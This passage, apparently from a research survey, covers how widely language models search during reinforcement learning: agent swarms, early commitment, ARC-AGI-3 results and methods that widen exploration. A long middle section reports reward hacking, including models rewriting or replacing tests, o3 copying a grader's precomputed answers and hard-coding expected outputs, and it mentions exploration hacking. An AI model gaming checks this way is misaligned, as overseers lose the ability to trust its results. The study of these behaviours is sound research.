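A swarm can also work without an orchestrator. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four identical agents that could message each other but had no leader or assigned roles. In one task, each agent explored its own copy of a 391-room maze, and the team succeeded if any agent reached the exit. A complete search could take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent could make.

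The agents were copies of Qwen3-1.7B that first imitated written demonstrations and then had reinforcement learning. The researchers compared them with agents that trained alone, counting a success if any of four independent copies found the exit:

| Four agents | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, shared reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Messages, individual rewards | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| No messages, shared reward | 69.8% | 70.3% |
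| Trained alone | 81.8% | 80.2% |

The agents that trained alone are the fairest comparison, because the team without messages had imitated demonstrations that included messages and so started at a disadvantage. The communicating team led the solo agents by 9.4 points with four agents and 7.3 points with six, but only the six-agent lead was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With eight or more agents the lead disappeared, because the solo agents nearly always found the exit too.

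The silent agents' failures resemble the shared defaults in Hou and Tang's puzzles. Every agent saw each room's doors listed in the same order, and silent agents favoured the first. They succeeded much less often when the exit lay behind the third door. Agents that could send messages claimed different branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was. The rooms they explored also overlapped nearly 50% less than the silent team's. Adding copies of one model therefore widens a search less than proportionally, unless something makes the copies take different routes.

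The agents didn't learn this division of labour from reinforcement learning alone. Without the demonstrations, the communicating team reached only 13.5% and the solo agents 15.1%. In a second task, where each agent held one number and the team had to list them all, a smaller model learned to share without demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 93.2% with a shared reward, but only to 12.5% with individual rewards, because many agents learned to read the others' numbers without sending their own. Jha and colleagues used only two tasks and one training run per condition, and larger models may behave differently.

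Avalon-M1 is a much larger system in which a chief agent hires specialists and loses reward for hiring fewer than its budget allows. A single agent given the same number of tokens and more time to think achieved about three-fifths of that system's gain. Comparisons that don't match computation can therefore overstate the benefit of delegation.

### Whether similar runs have committed too soon

An agent can also narrow its search by settling early on one reading of a task, which *When Agents Commit Too Soon* tries to detect by comparing internal activations across runs. Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering test, by searching for documents, with ten runs per question. At each step, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that represents its internal activity at the last token. They then averaged the cosine similarity over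 all pairs of runs:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

A value near 1 means that the runs have reached nearly the same internal state.

When a question's runs had more similar states at the fourth step, their lengths tended to be more consistent. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation. Two other models showed the same pattern, as did Llama on a second set of questions. A monitor given three partial runs could predict fairly well whether the full set of runs would vary.

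Much of this may reflect what the agents had read. Overlap in the text they retrieved was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.63, and once the researchers controlled for it, hidden-state similarity added nothing significant. The link also vanished on hard questions, where early commitment would be the greatest worry. The correlation there was −0.02, compared with −0.57 on easy questions.

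Similarity didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. It averaged 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Some of the "wrong" answers were probably right, which weakens this comparison. The grouping implies an accuracy of at most about 80%, but the ordinary agent scored 92.3% on the same questions in another experiment, where the grading accepted looser wording.

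In that experiment, the researchers told the agent to commit to a strategy after its third step. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy didn't improve. Compared with the ordinary agent's runs, they varied only 15% less, a difference that wasn't statistically significant after correction.

The measure therefore detects stable behaviour, which may be good or bad. For example, ten runs that find the same decisive document should agree. Detecting harmful commitment would require giving the agent evidence against its current reading and checking whether it changes course, which this experiment never did.

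### Exploring games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests something closer to that, since an agent has to revise its ideas as it learns how an unfamiliar game works. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the agent plays by pressing a few keys or clicking on a cell. It receives no rules or goal, so it has to experiment to find out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced.

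The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a the agent's number of actions. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it earns 25% of the credit for that level. Reasoning between moves is free. The benchmark therefore rewards well-chosen experiments and penalises trying everything, so a high score is evidence of efficient exploration more than of broad exploration.

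In March 2026, people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while frontier models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one.

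In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. This change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points with no further training, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. An agent can seem to explore poorly because it loses track of what it has tried.

Poor perception can have the same effect. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same opening level in several formats. Given the grid as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly hit walls and failed. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions. With an image, a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it needed 6, fewer than the human baseline of about 10. Each format had only one trial, but the differences are large.

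Smaller systems have improved quickly too. In June 2026, Tufa Labs won the first stage of a contest for open-source entries with a small model that plays by writing and running Python. Banwait lists its score on the hidden games as 1.21%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team won the final in December with 72.56%. But progress is uneven. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, compared with 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

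These results show that no fixed limit on exploration keeps language models far below people in games like these. The scores below 1% came from particular models with particular training, memory and input formats, and changing these was enough to reach the top of the scale within eight months. Any claim about how narrowly models explore should therefore include the model and the setup.

It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Developers can practise on 25 public games, and the official tests use different games in the same format. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles for the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but expects it to do best where results are easy to verify. The games also respond to every action, so an agent soon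 sees evidence against a wrong idea, whereas a model thinking through a mathematics problem gets no such feedback. And since an agent has to find only one way to win each level, it could get a perfect score even if it chose solutions as narrowly as the other frontier models that d'Aliberti and colleagues studied.

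## How narrow search relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that any program passes them. Recent frontier models still hack rewards, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, citing the developers' own model documentation.

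Both narrow and wide search could cause reward hacking. A model that settles for the first attempt that passes won't go on to look for a genuine solution, and a model that tries more things comes across more loopholes. These two claims are mostly about different things, so both could be true.

### Honest mistakes and exploits

Stopping early on a wrong answer is not reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list, and it submits one with a bug without checking it. The function fails the tests, so the model gets no reward and training makes that attempt less likely. If the model instead edits the tests so that the function passes, it may have searched just as little, but it gets the full reward and training makes the edit more likely.

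A buggy function can also pass because the tests are incomplete. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) don't count this alone as hacking. They look for signs that the program was written just to pass the tests, such as answers copied from them. The distinction affects the remedy. Extra attempts can fix an honest mistake if the verifier is sound, but if it is weak, they also give the model more chances to pass with a wrong program.

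### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose each attempt independently has a chance p of producing a genuine solution and a chance q of producing an exploit that the verifier also accepts. The model submits the first attempt that passes, and gives up after k attempts. Then

P(ends in an exploit) = q / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^k]

The fraction is the share of passes that come from exploits, which doesn't depend on k. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, which grows with k.

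| p | q | Attempts | Ends in a genuine solution | Ends in an exploit | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 1% | 10 | 38% | 8% | 54% |
| 5% | 1% | 50 | 80% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50 | 0.4% | 39% | 60% |

When p is 5%, one passing answer in six is an exploit, however long the model searches. Going from one attempt to fifty raises the chance of ending in an exploit from 1% to 16%, and the chance of a genuine solution from 5% to 80%. Counting exploits per task therefore makes wide search look like a cause of hacking, even though the rate per passing answer doesn't change. When p is only 0.01%, nearly every passing answer is an exploit, so extra search produces almost only exploits.

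Stopping at the first pass does harm if the model could have told genuine solutions from exploits. Suppose it makes all 50 attempts and submits a genuine solution whenever it has one. With p at 5%, the chance of ending in an exploit falls from 16% to 3%, and the chance of a genuine solution rises to 92%. With p at 0.01%, the chance of an exploit stays at 39% because the model rarely finds a genuine solution. To avoid exploits in that case, it would usually have to fail the task.

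An exploit and a genuine solution both score 1, so a model that has found a passing exploit has no incentive to keep searching for a genuine solution or to fail instead. Under a length penalty, continuing to search slightly lowers its reward.

Real attempts aren't independent either, since models tend to begin with the same approach. A model that searches narrowly will seldom find the loophole if its default is an honest method that usually works, but will usually stay with the exploit if that is its default.

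### Harder tasks with the same loopholes

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files. The tasks can be solved honestly, but the setup also leaves shortcuts open, as ordinary test setups often do. Each task has a harder version with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones.

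Exploit rates were higher on the harder versions for all 13 models. They rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rise as small as Sonnet 4.5's could be chance, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be. The calculation predicts such a rise if p falls while q stays the same. Tighter time limits may also have made the models more willing to use loopholes.

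In one episode, o3 had to pick certain entries out of a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. Instead, it used two calls to list the nearby files, find the grader's index of precomputed answers, and copy them. o3 found this loophole by exploring, then stopped searching once it settled for it.

Closing loopholes by restricting file access and tightening checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). This lowers q without changing how widely the model searches.

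Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share a base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, used an exploit in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was only reinforcement learning. The gap is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the models differ in all of their later training. The comparison also doesn't show whether narrow or wide search leads to more exploits. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied across attempts, but it also led R1-Zero to write longer chains of thought that reconsider earlier steps more often.

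Reinforcement learning also doesn't always change what a model is trying to do. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a test for reward-seeking, in which a model comes to prioritise its grader's approval over the task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the test to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find this change. A model could exploit loopholes without prioritising its grader's approval, so this result doesn't contradict Thaman's.

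### Shortcuts to a right answer

Early stopping and reward hacking overlap when a model guesses an answer, finds it fits some of the conditions, and submits it without ruling out other answers. Ren, Zhai and colleagues studied such shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026). Their main categories include enumeration, such as trying candidates in turn and stopping at the first that fits, and recalling a formula the solver is supposed to derive.

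A panel of language models judged whether each solution bypassed the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Among answers marked correct on the two harder levels, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models.

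These rates are rough. In a sample that experts also labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But with those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts wherever they make up less than about 30% of solutions, so the strongest models' true rates may be even lower than reported.

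Some of the flagged solutions are also good answers. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but the answer would satisfy anyone who only wanted the primes.

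When the team told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to as little as 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer up to 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models had mostly used shortcuts when they couldn't produce a derivation. This situation resembles the rows of the table with a tiny p.

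Training that rewards only the final answer might teach these shortcuts, but this is conjecture because Ren and colleagues compared finished models, not one model before and after reinforcement learning. Newer versions also weren't consistently worse. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini, while in the Claude Opus line it fell twice and then rose.

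### How an exploit enters training

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does in its rollouts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration decides which behaviours the reward function ever gets to evaluate. (A model could in principle use this to influence its own training by deliberately avoiding some behaviours, which Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) call *Exploration Hacking* and distinguish from reward hacking.)

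*Countdown-Code* shows how an exploit can get into the rollouts. The model receives the Countdown number puzzle as two code files. It is supposed to fill in an arithmetic expression in one file, and the other contains the test that checks it, but the model can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original puzzle, so they know exactly when the model has cheated.

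Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle. The team then took the models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The team had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them, sometimes when it couldn't find an honest answer.

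That small share was enough for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B to reach hacking rates of 80 to 90% during training. *Countdown-Code* states that all the models learned the exploit within 100 steps, but its detailed results show that hacking rates stayed close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B.

When the team removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and by the end the model was solving about 78% of the puzzles without cheating. Fine-tuning itself therefore did not cause the hacking.

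A rough calculation shows why a few examples can matter. Suppose each training step uses 32 problems with eight rollouts each. If a model cheats in 1.2% of rollouts, the same rate as in the examples it learned from, it will cheat about three times in the first step. If its chance of cheating is one in a million per rollout, there is about an 88% chance that it won't cheat at all in 500 steps. Imitation can therefore teach a model an exploit that it probably wouldn't have found through its own search.

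The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B mostly did not hack after training on the original data, which contained nearly 190 cheating examples. In smaller training sets of 2,000 examples, 100 cheating examples (5%) were enough to raise its hacking rate to about 80%.

Imitation also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always copied o4-mini's, replacing the test with one that always passes. Qwen2.5-3B, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match an expression it could work out.

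### From one exploit to a habit

Once an exploit appears, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the other rollouts for the same problem. GRPO strongly reinforces the only passing rollout in a group, even if it is a cheat, but the model learns nothing from a cheat if all the other rollouts pass honestly. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on the problems a model can't solve.

An exploit that always works can overtake an honest method that sometimes fails. Suppose a model uses the honest method in 60% of attempts and succeeds half the time, cheats successfully in 10%, and does something useless in the rest. The overall pass rate is 40%. By the drift rule for competing methods, the honest method's update is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.06, and the exploit's is 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. If cheating rises to 20% at the expense of the useless attempts, the pass rate reaches 50%. The honest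 method's success rate now equals the pass rate, so it gets no reinforcement, while the exploit's update grows to 0.1.

An honest method that worked 95% of the time would still be well ahead when cheating made up 10% of attempts. This may be why most of the eight models improved honestly under reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues similarly found that some models started cheating after their honest performance stopped improving, while others gave up honest solutions they could already produce.

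The rule that concentrates probability on a common correct solution also applies to exploits, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a similar process as rich-get-richer dynamics, in which a model's starting point strongly affects the result of training.

An exploit that works on every task has a further advantage, because training on each task can reinforce it. In Countdown, an honest expression solves only one puzzle, while replacing the test passes all of them. Using a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* similarly finds that reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are diverse enough.

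The habit can also carry over to tasks where the original exploit isn't available. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of their models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed them a few of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be hacks rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models had tampered with the files in Countdown, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the expected answers.

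### A formula for traits that spread

Biologists have an equation for how selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation, the Price equation, for a model in training. If an output keeps its trait score s throughout training, the change in the average score T in one step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

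where ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs that have the trait gain more probability than the rest.

Let s be 1 for an exploit and 0 for any other output. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are exploits, 30% are honest solutions and 60% fail. A training step multiplies the probability of each passing output, including exploits, by 1.3 and each failing output by 0.8. The covariance between s and the multiplier is 0.1 × 1.3 − 0.1, or 0.03, so the exploit rate rises to 13%. If none of the outputs are exploits, s is always 0, so the covariance is 0 and selection can't raise the exploit rate.

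Soubki and colleagues checked the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct. In runs where the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. Rewarding correct answers had produced a form of narrow search, in which the model took the first answer offered. Doing so was apparently more reliable than the model's own arithmetic, so training reinforced it.

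The equation accounts for a change after the update is known, but it doesn't predict what the update will be. A language model's outputs all depend on the same parameters, so training on one kind of output can produce another kind that no rollout contained, as the hard-coded answers on HumanEval suggest. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can act on those pressures directly.

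### Before the hacking is visible

An exploit may begin as a mistake. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that the models could exploit in three ways. They also scored the same programs on a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward. They studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model most closely.

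On one sorting task, the model wrote an honest solution at step 20. At step 40 it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and its reasoning described this as a correct answer. At step 80 it did the same but was unsure. By step 140 its reasoning stated that the object didn't sort anything but would pass the tests anyway.

Over the run, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Most of the hacking occurred in the last 60 steps, when its rate rose to about 65%.

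Beigi and colleagues also gave each saved version of the model a finished program and asked whether the program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used, if any. Other language models graded the replies. The model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at explaining exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Many abilities rise during training, so this order is weak evidence that one leads to the next. The researchers got stronger evidence by removing the patterns of internal activity associated with all three abilities. The model then hacked less and mostly kept its ordinary coding accuracy.

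When the researchers blocked some of the loopholes, the model moved to those still open. Hacking fell when they based the reward on the complete tests, but it returned quickly once they restored the incomplete ones. A model can therefore seem to have one fixed habit when it has learned something more flexible about what the tests miss.

### Exploits in a group of agents

A group of agents could combine the risks of wide and narrow search. If each of 50 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one finds it is 39%. If the agents can see each other's work, the rest might copy the exploit and stop searching. This would differ from starting useless sub-agents to collect a parallelism bonus, because the agents would be exploiting the task itself.

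### Varying the search directly

None of these studies changes how widely a model searches during training while keeping the loophole the same. Such an experiment could vary the number of rollouts per problem, the effort setting or the entropy, and count exploits both per task and per passing answer.

Khalifa and colleagues came closest when they varied the sampling temperature after training. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained to imitate examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token and 85.0% of the time at a temperature of 1. For Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, the rates were 60.7% and 60.0%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the larger model had collapsed onto a single response. But the two models differ in size and in the exploit they use, and the higher temperature may have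 turned some of the larger model's cheating into failed attempts rather than honest solutions.

Sampling more rollouts per problem would turn up exploits more often, but it would also make training more likely to reinforce a genuine solution alongside them, so the overall effect is hard to predict. If a model has a 5% chance of a genuine solution and a 1% chance of an exploit on each attempt, 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain an exploit. Of those groups, 70% contain no genuine solution, so training reinforces only the exploit in them. With 64 rollouts, 47% of groups contain an exploit, but only 4% of those lack a genuine solution.

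## Methods that widen the search

Developers can widen a model's search by changing the training reward, the number of answers in a response, the course of a single chain of reasoning, or how several chains run together. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems with known answers. A method that reinforces rare solutions would also reinforce rare exploits if the verifier accepted them, so the training methods below depend on a sound verifier.

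### Rewarding a team of attempts

Ordinary RLVR scores each rollout separately. Pass@k training scores a team of k rollouts, which earns 1 if at least one member is right. One version gives each rollout the average score of all the teams it could join. Suppose a model makes eight rollouts and the teams have four members. A right rollout always earns 1, because every team that includes it succeeds. A wrong rollout earns the share of its possible teams that contain a right one. These are the resulting advantages, before any scaling:

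| Right rollouts out of 8 | Ordinary, right | Ordinary, wrong | Team, right | Team, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.500 | −0.071 |
| 2 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.214 | −0.071 |
| 4 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.014 | −0.014 |
| 6 | 0.250 | −0.750 | 0 | 0 |

Under Pass@k training, a single successful rollout on a hard problem keeps more than half of its advantage, but almost no training signal remains once half the rollouts succeed. The method therefore gradually reduces the weight of easier problems, whereas Chen, Zheng and colleagues skipped the easiest ones entirely.

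It also slows the drift towards the most common solution. In the softmax model, the drift is multiplied by k(1 − J)^(k−1), where J is the success rate. With k = 4, this factor is 0.86 at a success rate of 40% and 0.004 at 90%. But the reward still treats all correct solutions the same, so it does nothing to bring back a rare one. It also provides little training signal for raising the success rate from 90% to 99%, an improvement that matters to anyone who takes a single answer.

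### Raising the weight of rare correct solutions

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method Lochab and colleagues propose, does distinguish between correct solutions. If n rollouts are right and GRPO would give each an advantage of A, UCPO gives rollout i an advantage of n × A × wᵢ, where

wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ × vᵢ/Σvⱼ

Here vᵢ is 1 divided by the model's probability of writing that rollout, and τ sets how strongly the method favours rare rollouts. With τ = 0, UCPO is ordinary GRPO. If three correct rollouts have probabilities in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, UCPO with τ = 0.2 multiplies their advantages by 0.87, 0.93 and 1.20. The total advantage stays the same, but more of it goes to the rarest solution. For any τ above zero, the objective has a single optimum, which splits the probability evenly among all the correct solutions.

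In practice, the weights depend on the probability of a whole written solution, so the method may reward unfamiliar wording as well as unfamiliar reasoning. An unusual phrasing of the common approach can count as rare, and a longer solution usually has a lower probability than a short one.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models with UCPO, GRPO, pass@k training and several other methods, using the same problems and the same number of rollouts. The other methods include a bonus for entropy in the objective, an entropy bonus added to the advantage, and F-GRPO, which weakens updates from problems the model usually solves. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

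| Method | Distilled 1.5B, pass@1 | pass@64 | Distilled 7B, pass@1 | pass@64 | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8% | 74.8% | 47.4% | 79.7% | 34.1% | 68.4% |
| Entropy in objective | 41.6% | 75.0% | 48.0% | 81.7% | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| Entropy in advantage | 40.1% | 75.5% | 46.4% | 83.1% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| F-GRPO | 39.1% | 77.4% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 71.6% |
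| Pass@k training | 35.1% | 77.9% | 42.7% | 79.9% | 28.8% | 71.1% |
| UCPO | 39.7% | 78.3% | 47.6% | 83.3% | 33.9% | 73.2% |

Pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points and raised pass@64 by 0.2 to 3.1 points, which is a poor trade for most users. UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 fell by 2 points on the smallest model and hardly changed on the other two. UCPO needs no extra rollouts, and its training steps take about as long as GRPO's.

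UCPO's average gain looks larger than it is because each AIME test has only 30 problems but counts as much as a test with several hundred. Of the roughly 1,300 problems across all five tests, UCPO solved between 13 and 26 more than GRPO. The researchers also chose τ = 0.2 after comparing settings on the same tests, and at τ = 0.5 pass@64 fell below GRPO's. The two distilled models were limited to 3,072 tokens per response, so the result may not carry over to long chains.

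The solutions also became more varied. With UCPO, 21.5% of equations were unique to one correct solution, compared with 18.2% with GRPO and 18.7% with pass@k training.

### Entropy bonuses and temperature

An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over all its options, including wrong ones. When all eight rollouts for a problem are right, GRPO's update is zero, so only the bonus acts, and it pushes probability back towards wrong answers. Lochab and colleagues saw this in their small softmax model, where 17 of the 20 outputs were wrong. A stronger bonus kept the correct outputs varied but put more probability on the wrong ones. In the language models, adding entropy to the objective reduced the share of unique equations to 15.4%, below GRPO's share.

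Raising the sampling temperature has a similar weakness. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model opens with its default approach 98% of the time and an alternative 2% of the time, and that at each of the solution's 50 subsequent steps it picks the right token with 99% probability and a wrong one with 1%.

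| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the alternative | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Gets through all 50 steps | 61% | 10% |
| Solves the problem with the alternative | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The higher temperature more than triples the number of attempts that start with the alternative, yet fewer of them succeed. Raising the temperature only where the model chooses an approach would work better. Even then, a very rare approach would stay rare. A temperature of 1.5 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million opening only to about one in 10,000.

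### Bonuses for rare final answers

A reward can also encourage exploration by counting final answers. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) first compared a model during training with repeated sampling from the untrained model, using the same number of samples per question. The model in training solved training questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. It also produced fewer different answers to questions it hadn't yet solved. GRPO gets no reward signal from such questions, so the narrowing must have spread from the solved ones, which supports the interference explanation.

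The number of possible answers turned out to be manageable, with fewer than 50 per question on average. Song and colleagues could therefore borrow a bonus from classical reinforcement learning:

b(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has already given answer a to question x. The bonus is 1 for a new answer, 0.5 after four appearances and 0.1 after a hundred. The researchers multiplied it by 0.1 or 0.2 before adding it to the advantage.

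This bonus is open to reward hacking, since a model could earn it by reasoning normally and then writing an unusual number at the end. The researchers therefore excluded the final answer's tokens from the update, so that training reinforces only the reasoning that led to the answer.

The plain bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. A version that subtracts a constant worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal until it has appeared four times and a negative one afterwards. Another version penalises an answer only for repeats within the current batch. If five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 7 and one answers 30, their penalties are 4/8, 1/8 and 0, before being multiplied by the same small factor.

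The table gives pass@32 on the test problems, averaged over three runs. "Best" is the highest score at any point in training, and "final" is the score at the end:

| Model and training problems | GRPO, best | GRPO, final | Constant, final | Batch penalty, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, easy | 46.5% | 39.5% | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium | 47.4% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, easy | 63.4% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
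| Qwen2.5-7B, medium | 62.7% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

The batch penalty beat GRPO at the end of training in every row, with no loss in pass@1. But GRPO's best score during training was higher than any method's final score, and the batch penalty's best score was within half a point of GRPO's. The penalty thus mainly slowed a decline that stopping earlier might have avoided, although a developer can't use test results to choose when to stop.

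At the best points, the bonus with a constant instead raised pass@1 by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Its effect on pass@32 ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.5. Exploring more answers during training apparently helped the model find better methods, which it then used consistently.

Neither version rewards a new way of reaching a familiar answer. Both also need a small set of possible answers. In programming, for example, two working programs are rarely identical, so almost every program would count as new.

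### Several answers in one response

A model can also list several answers in one response, where it can read its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate samples. Suppose a puzzle has three solutions and a model gives them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Three separate samples would include all three solutions only 4.8% of the time, whereas a list of three different solutions always would.

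Puri and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to give several answers. If the reward for this kind of training counted correct answers on a list of any length, a model could get full marks on any AIME problem by listing every whole number from 0 to 999. A fixed list length or a penalty for wrong entries would prevent this. When a problem has only one right answer, at most one entry in a list of three can be valid, so the list helps only if someone can pick that entry out. The list's success rate is also more comparable to pass@3 than to pass@1, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary model three attempts.

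Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that requires no training. The model lists several responses and states a probability for each. It generates these probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each response. A list of short answers uses few extra tokens, but a list of complete solutions can use as many tokens as sampling each solution separately.

A prompt can only elicit alternatives that the model can produce on request. Asking for a different method barely helped Zhou and Li's Countdown model, but random presentation order helped much more on Hou and Tang's puzzles.

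### Training a model to restart

A model can also start an extra attempt from within a chain. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to abandon a chain by writing that it would be better to redo the question. The model then starts again from the original problem.

For each training problem, the model writes eight responses. The researchers cut each one at a random point in its first 80%, and the model continues each opening eight times. A continuation earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it asks to restart, it earns the estimated chance that a restart would succeed:

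r = P(right) × (1 − P(restart)^R) / (1 − P(restart))

The probabilities come from continuations of the problem's other openings, and R is the number of restarts allowed, which was 5. If 30% of those continuations are right, 50% are wrong and 20% end in a request to restart, the expected reward for restarting is 0.3 × 0.99968/0.8, or about 0.375. The model should therefore finish its current chain only if that chain has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. Under ordinary RLVR, guessing would be better than giving up even with a 1% chance of being right.

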